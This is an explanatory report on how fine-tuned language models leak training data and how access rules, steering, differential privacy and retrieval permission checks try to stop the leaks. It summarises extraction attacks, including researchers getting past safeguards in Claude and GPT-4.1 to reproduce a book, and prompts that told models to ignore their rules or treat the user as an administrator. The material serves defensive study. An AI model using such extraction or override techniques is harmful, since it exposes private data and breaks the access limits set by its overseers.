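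They also counted successes differently. In the comparison with frequency, a name counted if it matched any name in the hospital's records, even a different patient's. A model can score well on this test by guessing common German names. When Szep and colleagues required the right name in the right place, a small Llama model produced one correct name before fine-tuning and an average of 0.8 afterwards. A weak link between repetition and this kind of guessing is poor evidence of whether repetition makes a particular secret easier to extract.

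### How many copies it takes

Noor, Lyu and Jiang tested repetition more directly in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026). They added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to a fine-tuning set of 75,000 examples and varied the number of copies from 1 to 50. The attacker again had the text that preceded each address or number. They trained each model three times, and the table compares the averaged results with the Enron figures.

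| Experiment and model | 1 copy | 2 copies | 5 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies | 50 copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Al Sahili and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 73.6% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Al Sahili and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 94.4% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Noor and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 0.2% | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% | 100% |
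| Noor and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B | 0.8% | 9.1% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 100% |
| Noor and colleagues, Gemma-3-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 61.7% |
| Noor and colleagues, VaultGemma-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 45.8% |

Each group in the main experiment contained different secrets, so one group might have been easier to reproduce than another by chance. To rule this out, Noor and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B on the same 50 secrets at several levels of repetition. The model reproduced none of them after one copy, 36% after five and 98% after fifty, which shows that repetition itself makes the difference, at least in this setting.

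The same Llama model leaked a third of the numbers that appeared only once in its training data in one experiment, and none in the other. The experiments used different secrets, and earlier training may have inflated the Enron figure. The training settings probably matter a great deal too. Al Sahili and colleagues used a learning rate 20 times higher and updated the weights after every 4 examples instead of every 64, so a single email could change the weights much more.

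Another part of the audit supports this explanation. Noor and colleagues also trained each model with settings chosen to get the best performance on its tasks. With ten copies of each secret, leakage rose from 1.1% to 93.6% for Gemma-3-1B and from zero to 95.8% for VaultGemma-1B. Llama's rate hardly changed. An office that tunes its settings for accuracy alone could cause a similar increase in leakage without noticing.

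VaultGemma's developers pretrained it with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single training example. This protects only the pretraining data.

Repetition also makes text from a model's original training easier to recover. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports that a model named Comma reproduced the next 50 tokens of a training document 0.9% of the time if the passage appeared once, and 48.5% of the time if it appeared ten times or more, though only 26 passages were in the second group. Some experiments report far higher rates for text that appears once. Al Sahili and colleagues recovered about half of such passages from an older model, GPT-Neo, but they used a public benchmark whose designers had picked passages that are fairly easy to extract.

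An office may have more copies of a secret than it realises. The restructuring plan probably went through several drafts, and people may have pasted its main paragraph into emails. Software can remove exact duplicates before training, but *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) warns that this is not enough, because exact repetition isn't the only cause of memorization. "Final V2" and "Final V3" would both stay in the training data if they differed by one sentence.

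The office can't easily predict which of its secrets an attack will recover, either. Noor and colleagues tested three standard statistical scores for memorization against the secrets their attack recovered. The best score ranked a recovered secret above an unrecovered one only 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Trying to extract the secrets directly is a more reliable check.

### When reproduced text proves memorization

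Suppose Boris asks the assistant about the future of his desk, and it writes "the desk will close at the end of March". This might come from the plan, or it might just be a likely way to finish a sentence about a desk that is closing. To tell which, he would need to know how often a model that wasn't trained on the plan produces such a sentence.

Cooper and colleagues turn this idea into a test called a *matched comparison*. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the training cutoff of an open model, OLMo 2 32B, and 5,000 similar passages from articles dated after the cutoff. The model can't have memorized the later passages. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it produced the next 10 tokens exactly.

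The model reproduced 7.54% of the passages from its training data and 1.84% of the later passages, which it had not been trained on. Good prediction alone would therefore produce about 24% of the apparent extraction rate. The comparison can't identify which matches were false, but a researcher who tested only the training passages would have counted every match as memorized.

Longer passages are much more convincing evidence of memorization. When the model had to produce 50 tokens, it succeeded on 0.74% of the training passages and on only one of the 5,000 later ones. That passage turned out to be in the training data too.

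The test is more precise when the researcher can read the model's probabilities. Suppose an office has 999 documents that are similar to the plan but were never in the training set. It calculates the probability that the model assigns to a passage from each document and finds the tenth-highest. If a passage from the plan scores above that, the office can conclude that the model has memorized it. The chance of reaching this conclusion about a passage that was never in training is at most 1%. A lower score doesn't rule out memorization, because a different prompt might still bring the passage out.

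Models memorize much more text, in this sense, than an attacker could practically extract. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a later book by the same author and found that Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model than those in the fine-tuning experiments, had memorized 68.5% of the older book. An attacker with 100,000 tries per passage could expect to extract only 12.3% of it word for word. Some memorized passages were so improbable that generating one, at a thousand tries a second, would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

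The comparison also accounts for prompts that contain the answer. If a user types a sentence and asks the model to repeat it, the model will usually do so whether or not the sentence was in its training data. The two rates are then equal, so the output does not count as memorization.

In the hospital experiment, Szep and colleagues reworded their prompt as a request to recover lost data, and the number of matches with names in the hospital's records rose from 1,604 to 46,186. The same prompt produced 45,637 matches before fine-tuning, when the model had not yet trained on those private records, so nearly all of the increase must come from guessing names. Szep and colleagues instead take the increase as a sign that simpler prompts underestimate memorization.

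*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a copyrighted book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, criticises how that figure was measured. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* counted matches of as few as five words, when the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Its prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages that the models were supposed to produce. The criticism applies to the headline figure, but the paper also found some matches of hundreds of words, which are good evidence of memorization. Cooper says that people considering copyright lawsuits have asked about citing the paper.

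A minimum of 50 tokens suits books better than office secrets. A phone number or a source's name is only a few tokens long, but it can do harm on its own. For short secrets, whether the model could have guessed the text matters more than its length. A model that has never trained on a random ten-digit number has almost no chance of producing it, but it could easily guess "the desk will close". A correct guess may still cause trouble for Carla, but removing the plan from the training set would not have prevented the guess.

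### Later training can bring back older secrets

Training a model further can make it easier to extract text that was previously hard to get. In *Sleeping Secrets* (October 2026), Li, Chen and colleagues trained models on people's names and email addresses from the Enron collection, then on unrelated Wikipedia text. After the second round of training, one of the models, GPT-2 Medium, gave the correct address for 42 out of 100 people.

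Next, they fine-tuned that model on 50 name-and-address pairs it had generated itself, without supplying any real addresses. Afterwards the model gave the correct address for 63 of the 100 people. Across six models, this training revived between 6 and 21 addresses per hundred.

The improvement depended on what the model had learned before the extra training. To check whether the extra training had simply helped it guess by teaching it how Enron's addresses look, Li and colleagues applied the same changes to a matched model that had never trained on the 100 target addresses. That model got 13 right both before and after the changes. This score is also a useful baseline, since some addresses are easy to work out from a name.

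The extra training didn't need to mention the people whose addresses were recovered. When Li and colleagues used only names from outside the memorized and target sets, the number of addresses recovered from GPT-2 Medium still rose from 42 to about 57.

The effect weakened sharply when the researchers replaced the addresses with random pairings, so it might not revive something like a random password. It almost disappeared after they had used a method designed to make a model forget specific information. Recovery went from 71.0% to 71.3% in one test and stayed at 32.0% in another. The attacker must also be able to fine-tune the model and read its probabilities, which Boris can't do from a chat window.

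A technician with a copy of the weights could do both. The office might also make old private data recoverable again by accident, for example by using a new staff directory to fine-tune an assistant that was trained on old personnel files. Li and colleagues didn't test that case, but real names and addresses worked even better than generated ones in most of their comparisons. An office that has tested its assistant for leaks should test it again after retraining it.

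### Whole books from commercial models

Most of the models in the fine-tuning experiments had fewer than five billion weights, which is small by current standards. Larger models generally memorize more. In tests by Al Sahili and colleagues on the same benchmark passages, extraction rose from about 20% for a model with 125 million weights to about 71% for one with 6 billion.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, showed that large commercial systems can reproduce very long texts. In August and September 2025 they gave four of them a short piece from the beginning of a book, asked for an exact continuation, and kept asking for more. They counted only long stretches that matched the book almost word for word. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they recovered the following shares:

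| Model | Share of the book recovered |
| --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

Gemini and Grok complied with the request directly. The researchers first had to get past safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The settings differed between models, so the figures don't rank the systems by risk. Newer models have since replaced all four.

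The Claude result shows that safeguards can make a model refuse to produce a book even though its weights still hold nearly all of the text. An office that fine-tunes a model on the restructuring plan and then instructs it never to discuss the plan would be relying on the same kind of protection.

Attempts on most of the other books recovered much less text. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10% or less. Popular books are probably easier to extract because the web contains many copies and quotations of them. The fine-tuning experiments are a better guide to how often a model would leak an internal document that appears once or twice in its training set.

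### Leaks in different words

The plan might contain the sentence "The China desk will close on 31 March and its staff will transfer to the Iraq desk." If Boris asks about his goals for the spring, the assistant might reply that he should prepare to join Amira's team in April. That reply reveals the secret but shares hardly any wording with the plan, so a test that searches the model's output for sentences from the plan would miss it.

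Wang and Li looked for rewording as well as exact copying. After full fine-tuning with 20 copies of each text, their software classified more than half of a small GPT-2 model's samples as paraphrases of its training data. With low-rank fine-tuning, the share was again close to zero, but the attacker still had no text to start from.

Efforts to suppress exact copying can leave paraphrases in place. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) describes a method that changes a model's internal activity to reduce memorized output. At a weak setting, the model reproduced fewer passages exactly, but the share of outputs that were close in meaning to the training text without matching it rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. According to the paper, this measure can't separate leaks from harmless similarity, since texts on the same subject often resemble each other. Still, anyone testing only for exact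 matches would have seen an improvement and might not have checked for paraphrases.

Testing whether a model paraphrases its training data is harder because there is no fixed string to search for. One approach is to compare a model trained on a document with one that wasn't. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) describes a statistical version, *counterfactual memorization*, which measures how much a model's prediction of a text changes when that text is in the training set.

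For a simpler test of its own documents, an office could fine-tune one copy of the assistant with the restructuring plan and another without it, then ask both the same questions about dates, budgets and staff. If only the first copy repeatedly gives March as the China desk's closing date, the plan has leaked, even if the answers don't use the plan's wording. Low-rank fine-tuning makes a second copy affordable, but someone allowed to read the plan has to write the questions and mark the answers.

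## Who may use a model trained on restricted documents

An organisation that trains a model on restricted documents has to decide who may use it. The Pentagon faces this question on a large scale. In March 2026 *MIT Technology Review* reported that the Pentagon was discussing letting AI companies train versions of their models on classified data. Until then, commercial models on classified networks could process secret material but could not be trained on it, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Training would put information from surveillance reports and battlefield assessments into the models' weights.

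### The Pentagon's plan

The training would take place in a data centre accredited for classified work, using a copy of the company's model. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Officials first wanted to see how well models performed after training on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, worried mainly that a model trained on restricted documents and shared by the whole department could give people information that their clearance does not cover, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. He was less worried about secrets reaching the public, because only the military would use the model.

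A sealed data centre does not stop a model from leaking restricted documents to users inside it. AFCEA, an association for people who work in military communications and electronics, has published a proposal to teach a model military language from unclassified texts, then train it on "vast, curated libraries of classified data" inside an air-gapped system. All the model's users would be inside that system too.

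It is unclear whether any of this training has begun. German wrote in April that the March report had drawn immediate criticism. In September Vincent described the military's classified AI work in some detail but did not mention training on classified data. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, examined agreements that the Pentagon signed with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. All four provide for a two-way exchange of data, but this does not necessarily permit training on classified data.

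The military's move away from Anthropic points to a practical drawback of the plan to train models on classified reports. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that he wanted several models because the industry changes every month. The Pentagon would have to repeat the training for each replacement and guard or destroy the old copy, whereas a library of the reports can be used with whichever model is newest.

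### Why weights have no permissions

Weights have no ACLs because training mixes the effects of all the documents. Suppose a weight starts at 0.500, and training on the handbook raises it by 0.003, the Iraq report lowers it by 0.001, and the restructuring plan raises it by 0.002. It ends at 0.504. No one can tell from that number how much the plan contributed, and the model uses the same weight to answer both Boris and Carla.

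A record of every adjustment wouldn't solve this. The size of each adjustment depends on the weights at that moment, so subtracting the plan's 0.002 would not produce the model the office would have had without the plan.

The office could check the model's answers instead. Many companies already use *data loss prevention* software, which searches outgoing text for patterns such as card numbers. But Bhatt and colleagues point out that this software cannot detect whether an answer came from training documents that the person asking is not allowed to read.

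### The all-documents rule

Bhatt and colleagues propose letting a person use a fine-tuned model only if they are authorised to read every document in its fine-tuning set. This rule applies to the whole model instead of to each answer. To build a model for a particular group, an office may therefore train only on documents that everyone in the group can read.

If Carla may read all the training documents, she could have looked up anything the model reveals from them. This is true whether the model repeats a document or paraphrases it, so nobody has to estimate how much an attacker could extract. The rule assumes a publicly available base model because the model must be free of the organisation's secrets before it is trained on these documents.

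The rule has a gap because it considers documents one at a time. A model trained on hundreds of reports might help Amira connect facts that no single report connects. If the combination is more sensitive than its parts, the ACLs won't reflect that.

To find out which models the rule allows, Bhatt and colleagues draw the permissions as a graph, with people on one side, documents on the other, and a line from each person to every document they may read. An office may train a model on a set of documents for a group of people if everyone in the group has a line to every document in the set. Mathematicians call such a combination of people and documents a *biclique*.

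The invented office has eight lines, and four bicliques are worth considering. The last column gives the number of permitted pairs for each biclique, which is the number of people times the number of documents.

| Training documents | Who may use the model | People covered | Documents covered | Permitted pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handbook | Amira, Boris, Carla | 3 of 3 | 1 of 4 | 3 |
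| Handbook, Iraq report | Amira, Carla | 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 4 |
| Handbook, China source report | Boris, Carla | 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 4 |
| All four documents | Carla | 1 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 4 |

If everyone in the office may use the model, it can be trained only on the handbook, and such a model probably isn't worth training. Adding the Iraq report makes the model more useful to Amira but excludes Boris. Adding the restructuring plan as well leaves Carla as the only user. Adding a document never increases the number of people who may use a model, and often reduces it.

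The office could train three models, one each for Amira, Boris and Carla, on everything that person may read. But a large organisation may have nearly as many different sets of permissions as employees, and Bhatt and colleagues call a separate model for every user "prohibitively expensive".

Under the rule, a model shared by the whole Pentagon could be trained only on documents that all its users may read. That would exclude compartmented intelligence, which is probably much of the reason to train on classified data.

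### How Copilot Tuning chooses documents and users

Microsoft offers an early version of this method in Copilot Tuning, a product that lets large organisations fine-tune models on their own data. In the simplest case, an administrator names the people who should have the model. The program goes through the documents once and keeps those that all of them may read. For Amira and Carla, it would keep the handbook and the Iraq report.

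If the administrator has no preference, the program looks for the biclique with the most permitted pairs. Trying every possible group soon becomes impractical: three people can form only 7 groups, but thirty can form more than a billion. The problem is *NP-complete*, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. Bhatt and colleagues therefore use a shortcut, which tries only the groups that already appear on an ACL:

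1. Take one ACL, such as the Iraq report's, which lists Amira and Carla.
2. Find every document that all the people on it may read. Here, those are the handbook and the Iraq report.
3. Add anyone else who may read all of those documents. Here, there is nobody.
4. Discard the result if it has too few people or too few documents.
5. Otherwise, multiply the number of people by the number of documents, which gives 2 × 2 = 4.
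6. Do the same for every other ACL and choose the highest score.

In the invented office, this produces a three-way tie at 4. Requiring at least two users would rule out the model for Carla alone, but someone would still have to choose between the Iraq desk and the China desk. The score also counts every document equally, so the handbook matters as much as the China source report. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that a later version could give some people or documents more weight.

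The shortcut can miss the best answer. Suppose an office has three reports, and each is open to Carla and a different analyst. Carla and all three reports would make 3 permitted pairs. But no ACL lists Carla alone, so the program never tries that group and selects one report with two readers, which makes only 2 pairs. This makes the model less useful but doesn't expose anything, because every combination the program considers satisfies the rule. Bhatt and colleagues expect the shortcut to work well in companies where a few groups control access to most of the documents.

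### When someone loses access after training

When document permissions change after training, the model's weights stay the same. Bhatt and colleagues say that security must be maintained through such changes, but leave the problem to future work.

Suppose Amira has been using the model trained on the handbook and the Iraq report, and then moves to another desk. The office can still follow the rule by blocking her from the model. To do this, it has to check her current permissions against the full list of training documents whenever she uses the model, since a list of users approved on the day of training would be out of date. She also loses any help the model gave her with the handbook, because the office can't withdraw only the part that came from the Iraq report.

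The problem grows with the size of the training set. Imagine a model trained on 10,000 documents, each with a one-in-10,000 chance every month that its owner removes Amira from the ACL. If these changes are independent, her chance of keeping access to every document for a month is:

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%

She would therefore have a 63% chance of losing access to the model within a month, even though she would probably lose access to only one or two documents. Real permission changes tend to come in batches, when people change jobs or projects end, so the true figure could be much lower. But with a large training set, some small change is likely to shut people out of the model.

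The office could instead retrain the model without the document that Amira can no longer access. It would have to start from the original model or from a copy saved before training on that document. It would also have to delete every copy of the old model.

If someone had mistakenly saved the restructuring plan in a folder open to the whole office on the day of training, Copilot Tuning could have included it in a model for everyone there without breaking the rule. Correcting the folder's ACL the next morning would have protected the file, but the model could still have revealed information from it.

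### Separate adapters for each group

Low-rank fine-tuning reduces the storage needed to keep several models, because each one needs only its own small set of added weights, called an *adapter*. The office could run one shared model with an Iraq adapter and a China adapter, and load whichever one the user has permission to use.

A program outside the model makes that choice, so Boris's request never uses weights that were trained on the Iraq report. This applies the all-documents rule to each adapter rather than to the whole model, and it gives the same protection if every user of an adapter may read all the documents it was trained on. When a document's ACL narrows, the office has to retrain only the adapters trained on that document.

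People with several kinds of access are harder to serve. Carla needs both desks' information, so the office would have to train a third adapter on both reports or find a way to run two adapters together. Ten compartments can form 1,023 combinations, although most organisations would need only a fraction of them.

*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that separate adapters scale poorly as the number of roles and permission levels grows. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds that they are expensive to train and hard to update when permissions change. These concerns are reasonable, but neither paper compares its method with separate adapters, so the experiments don't show how large the difference is.

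### Steering one model by role

Both groups instead try to make one shared model behave differently for each user by working with its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a request. Sun and colleagues found that telling a model what a user may see shifts these numbers in consistent directions. Their method, PERMIT, learns the directions from examples and then shifts the activations to match the current user's permissions, without changing the model's main weights.

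The test of PERMIT used questions about healthcare documents, with four roles, such as doctor and accountant, and four levels of permission for each role. The restricted information was always in the model's context. The table gives the share of answers that leaked restricted information and a quality score from 0 to 1, which is higher when answers include the permitted facts and state them correctly.

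| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: leaks | Llama 3.1 8B: quality | Qwen 2.5 7B: leaks | Qwen 2.5 7B: quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No permission rules | 96.8% | 0.853 | 97.0% | 0.773 |
| Rules written in the prompt | 9.0% | 0.832 | 42.2% | 0.538 |
| ControlNet, an earlier steering method | 1.0% | 0.616 | 17.7% | 0.617 |
| PERMIT, best version | 0.0% | 0.828 | 2.5% | 0.804 |

PERMIT stopped far more leaks than written rules did, with little or no loss in quality. However, Llama's leak rate rose from zero to 1.0% of answers when prompts told the model to ignore its rules or to treat the user as an administrator. With written rules, the same attacks leaked 14.0%. Sun and colleagues say that PERMIT offers no formal guarantee and should strengthen existing access controls, not replace them.

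Zhang and colleagues use a method that requires no training. They calculate the average activations for requests from each of five company departments. When a new request comes in, the program measures how far its activations are from the average for the user's department. It answers normally if the distance is small and refuses if it is very large. For distances in between, it pushes the activations towards the average for the user's department and away from those for the others.

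Zhang and colleagues tested three models on questions from an 11,000-question collection. Without permission rules, attackers who pretended to have another role succeeded about 90% of the time. Written rules cut this to 28–31%, and steering cut it to 8–10%. Replies took 10–25% longer. They also report up to 86.5% fewer violations on ordinary questions, but violations were already rare, with rates falling from 2.5–4.7% to below 1%.

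These results are not strong evidence about secrets in a model's weights. In the healthcare test, a retrieval program could have prevented the leaks by leaving the restricted text out of the context. Zhang and colleagues used unmodified public models, which had never been trained on a company's restricted documents. Neither experiment tested whether steering can stop a model from revealing something it memorized during fine-tuning.

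An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 9% chance of success, Boris would have a 61% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because some secrets may be extractable on the first try and others not at all. A low average rate would offer the office little reassurance if the restructuring plan were easy to extract.

### A provable limit on extraction

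Some methods provably limit what an attacker can learn. In *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*, Segal, Elovici and Shabtai (2026) combine the predictions of two models fine-tuned on different data. If only one model was trained on a secret, the other's predictions can limit the probability of revealing it.

They give an example with ten possible outputs, which could be the digits from 0 to 9. Suppose a model that memorized Carla's phone number gives the correct next digit a probability of 91%, and each of the other nine digits 1%. A model that never saw the number gives all ten digits 10%. An older method takes the lower of the two probabilities for each digit, then scales the results up so that they add to 100%. The correct digit ends up with:

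0.10 / (0.10 + 9 × 0.01) ≈ 53%

That is still a strong hint. The first model's certainty about one digit lowers its probabilities for all the others, which makes the two models seem to differ on every digit. Segal and colleagues correct for this by dividing each model's probabilities by their geometric mean (a kind of average) before taking the lower values. The correct digit then gets only 15%.

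The difference grows over several digits. If the same probabilities applied to each of the last four digits, the model that memorized them would produce all four correctly 69% of the time. The older method would reduce this to about 8%, and the corrected method to about 0.05%. A random guess would succeed 0.01% of the time.

For each prediction, their full method, SCP-Δr, keeps the effect of fine-tuning on only a few influential tokens (20 out of 32,000 in their evaluation) and sets the rest to match the original model. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can gain little information from the result. In their tests, it resisted extraction better than earlier methods of this kind, with no observable loss of quality.

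The protection works only if at least one of the two models is safe for the prompt. If "Final V2" of the restructuring plan went into one training set and "Final V3" into the other, both models might give the closing date a high probability, and then the combination would too. An office would have to find all the related files and keep them in the same training set, which is difficult when people have pasted parts of the plan into emails.

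### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result of training. A training method T has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and for any set of outcomes S:

P[T(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[T(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller value of the privacy parameter ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. Suppose ε is 0.5, so e^ε is about 1.65. If a model trained without the restructuring plan had a 1% chance of telling Boris that his desk will close in March, a model trained with the plan could have at most a 1.65% chance. The limit covers paraphrases as well as exact copies, and it also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet.

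Developers usually achieve differential privacy by limiting how far each training example can move the model's weights, then adding random noise. The noise hides the effect of any one example but also makes the model less accurate. Many versions of differential privacy allow a small probability, written δ (delta), that the privacy guarantee fails.

The guarantee is much weaker for information that appears in several records. Suppose twelve files discuss the closure of the China desk. To compare a dataset that contains all twelve with one that contains none, remove them one at a time:

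- Removing the first file changes the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most e^ε.
- Removing the second changes it by another factor of at most e^ε, so the total is at most e^ε × e^ε = e^(2ε).
- After all twelve, the total is at most e^(12ε).

A method that protects one record with parameter ε protects k related records with parameter kε. With twelve files and ε at 0.5, the parameter for the group is 6, and e^6 is about 403. The 1% chance in the earlier example could rise as high as 100% without breaking the guarantee. To protect all twelve files as well as the original setting protected one, the office would have to reduce ε to about 0.04, which requires much more noise.

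This is the main reason that Bhatt and colleagues reject differential privacy for company data. They say that a useful model often needs a large ε even when only single records are protected, and that protecting whole groups of documents makes the method unworkable. They don't report an experiment that measures the loss of usefulness. The calculation supports their concern, but kε is only an upper limit, and a real model might leak far less.

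Differential privacy also cannot distinguish between users. If the China source report is the only document that names a particular source, training that hides the name from Boris also hides it from Carla, who is allowed to know it. SCP-Δr has the same difficulty with facts that only one of its models has learned. Both methods are better suited to teaching a model what many documents have in common, such as how the office writes its reports.

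### Certainty and its cost

Bhatt and colleagues object that most existing defences, including filters, changes to the training data and differential privacy, make a leak less likely without ruling it out. The objection is strong against filters and would apply equally to steering, because an attacker can keep looking for a prompt that works and nobody can say in advance how often one will. It is weaker against differential privacy, which puts a proven limit on how much the training data can add to the chance of a leak, although a useful model may need a very loose limit.

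The all-documents rule gives certainty only about the decision it controls, and it still relies on accurate ACLs, secure sign-in and a program that keeps checking permissions after training. A real organisation might have to leave out many documents or users to follow the rule, but Bhatt and colleagues give no figures for how many. Microsoft has a commercial interest in the rule because it sells a product based on it.

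How much the office should give up for certainty depends on the secret. If a model reveals the name of a covert source once, nobody can undo the harm, so a 1% leakage rate is far too high. For such documents, the office should follow the strict rule or leave them out of training. For a model trained on widely available documents, the office could still apply SCP-Δr or differential privacy as a second layer of protection, in case someone has set an ACL too loosely.

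The office would then supply its restricted documents through retrieval, where a program can check permissions for each question. Bhatt and colleagues want the same principle to apply to retrieval, with permissions checked for everyone involved in the conversation.

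## How a retrieval system checks permissions, and where the check fails

Nobody can attach permissions to a model's weights, but a retrieval system looks up documents for every question, so it can check each time whether the person asking may read them. The check relies on a copy of each document's access control list. The system has to make that copy, attach it to the right text, keep it current and compare it with the right person's identity. A mistake in any of these steps can put a confidential restructuring plan in the model's context when the person asking isn't allowed to read it, even if the access control list on the original file is correct.

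### Copying documents and their permissions

A retrieval system usually searches copies of documents. A program called an indexer goes through the office's files on a schedule and adds the text of new and changed ones to the index. If it copies the text without the permissions, anyone who can search the index can read everything in it.

Copying a file's permissions takes some work because the file often inherits them from the folder or site that contains it. In SharePoint, Microsoft's product for storing office documents, permissions pass down from a site to its libraries, folders and files unless someone sets different ones lower down. Microsoft offers an indexer that works out the resulting permissions for each file and saves them in Azure AI Search, a service for building retrieval systems.

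The saved list can then fall out of date. Suppose Carla notices that too many people can open the restructuring plan. If she changes permissions set on the plan itself, the indexer picks up the change on its next successful run. If the plan inherits its permissions from a folder and she changes the folder's permissions, the indexer misses the change, and the index keeps the old list until somebody orders a refresh. Either change locks Boris out of the file in SharePoint, so Carla has no reason to suspect that they affect the index differently. A preview version from May 2026 behaves this way. Earlier versions read each file's permissions once and updated them only if someone indexed the file again.

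Even a permission change that the indexer detects takes time to reach the index. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a project for a customer with highly sensitive files, in which people who had lost access to a document might still see its contents until the indexer next ran. The customer accepted this delay. If an indexer runs once a night, a change made at a random time takes 12 hours on average to reach the index. To shorten the delay, the engineers suggest starting a run whenever SharePoint reports a permission change.

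A system's record of who belongs to a group can go stale even when a file's ACL is correct. When Amira leaves the Iraq desk, the Iraq report's ACL still lists "Iraq desk", but she no longer belongs to that group. Azure AI Search looks up a user's groups when the question arrives. With Amazon's Bedrock service, according to AWS's *Document-level access controls*, the application sends the user's email address, and Bedrock works out the groups from data it collected the last time it went through the files. Amira would therefore keep her access until the next collection. Microsoft's engineers advise against identifying people by email address, because addresses change, and recommend permanent ID numbers.

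Microsoft's indexer doesn't copy every permission. It ignores links that let everyone in the organisation open a file, so people who rely on such a link won't find the file through the assistant. This is inconvenient but doesn't expose data. The indexer also ignores a type of SharePoint policy that can restrict access, so the assistant could show people files that the policy would block. An office that needs SharePoint's full set of rules can have the assistant query SharePoint directly for each question, as Microsoft recommends, which also avoids relying on a copied ACL that may be out of date.

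### Splitting documents and computing embeddings

The indexer usually splits each document into passages, so that the assistant can retrieve the relevant paragraph of a report instead of all 80 pages. Each passage becomes a separate entry in the index and needs its own copy of the ACL. If the indexer splits the restructuring plan into ten passages and attaches the ACL to only nine, the tenth has no record of who may read it.

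A default chosen when the system was built determines what happens to the tenth passage. Azure AI Search can't return a passage that lacks its permission fields, so even Carla, who is allowed to read it, would miss it. Another system might treat a passage without an ACL as open to everyone. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested that second default on 192 documents in *Protection Is Not One Event*. With complete labels, a permission filter blocked the forbidden documents. When 12.5% of the labels were missing, the models again copied protected text word for word in 9.4% to 12.5% of tests. The leakage was about as large as the share of missing labels, as expected if every unlabelled document is open.

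A separate model then computes each passage's *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same for the user's question, and the search finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Closeness doesn't depend on whether the user is allowed to read the passage. The restructuring plan mentions that staff will move to the Iraq desk, so it may be an excellent match for a question about Iraq, whoever asks it.

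In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) tested retrieval with and without a permission check. They set up 300 documents for three invented departments, then had users from one department ask 300 questions about another department's documents. Without the check, at least one forbidden passage came back for 98–100% of the questions, which is unsurprising because the questions asked for forbidden material. With the check, no forbidden passages came back, and a process that takes several seconds took about 19 milliseconds longer.

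They also tried 90 prompts that told the system to ignore its rules or were written as if they came from someone else. Between 62% and 80% of these retrieved forbidden text without the check, and none did with it. The program that compares identities and ACLs runs outside the model, so persuasive wording doesn't affect it.

### Whose identity makes the search

An assistant usually searches with at least two identities. The application's service account proves to the search service that the application may use the index, and Boris's own identity determines what he may read. Microsoft requires both for Azure AI Search, so the application sends its own credentials along with a token from Boris's sign-in that proves who he is.

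Two earlier preview versions of the service returned every matching document when an application sent only its own credentials and no user token. If a programmer forgot to pass on the user's token, the assistant would have seemed to work very well because it found everything. Microsoft changed this in November 2025, and a request without a user token now returns only documents that are open to everyone. If the service can't look up someone's permissions, it returns an error instead of a partly filtered list.

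Service accounts need wide access because an indexer can't copy files it can't open. Microsoft's engineers warn against the usual shortcut, a permission that lets the indexer read every SharePoint site in the organisation. In their project, an administrator had to approve each site. This limits what an intruder could do with a stolen account, but it doesn't limit what Boris can retrieve from the sites the indexer has copied.

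An agent can also search with the permissions of the person who built it. Suppose Carla uses Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, to make one that answers questions about holidays, and connects it to the office's files with her own account. When Boris asks how much leave he can carry over, the agent searches with Carla's permissions and could find the restructuring plan. The permission check works as designed and approves the request, because Carla is allowed to read the plan.

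Microsoft warns that this arrangement can give users information that only the builder's account may access. By default, builders may choose whether an agent uses their account or each user's own, but administrators can require the user's. Under that requirement, agents that run overnight or in the background stop working because nobody is there to sign in. For those agents, the office could create an account that can open only the files every recipient may read.

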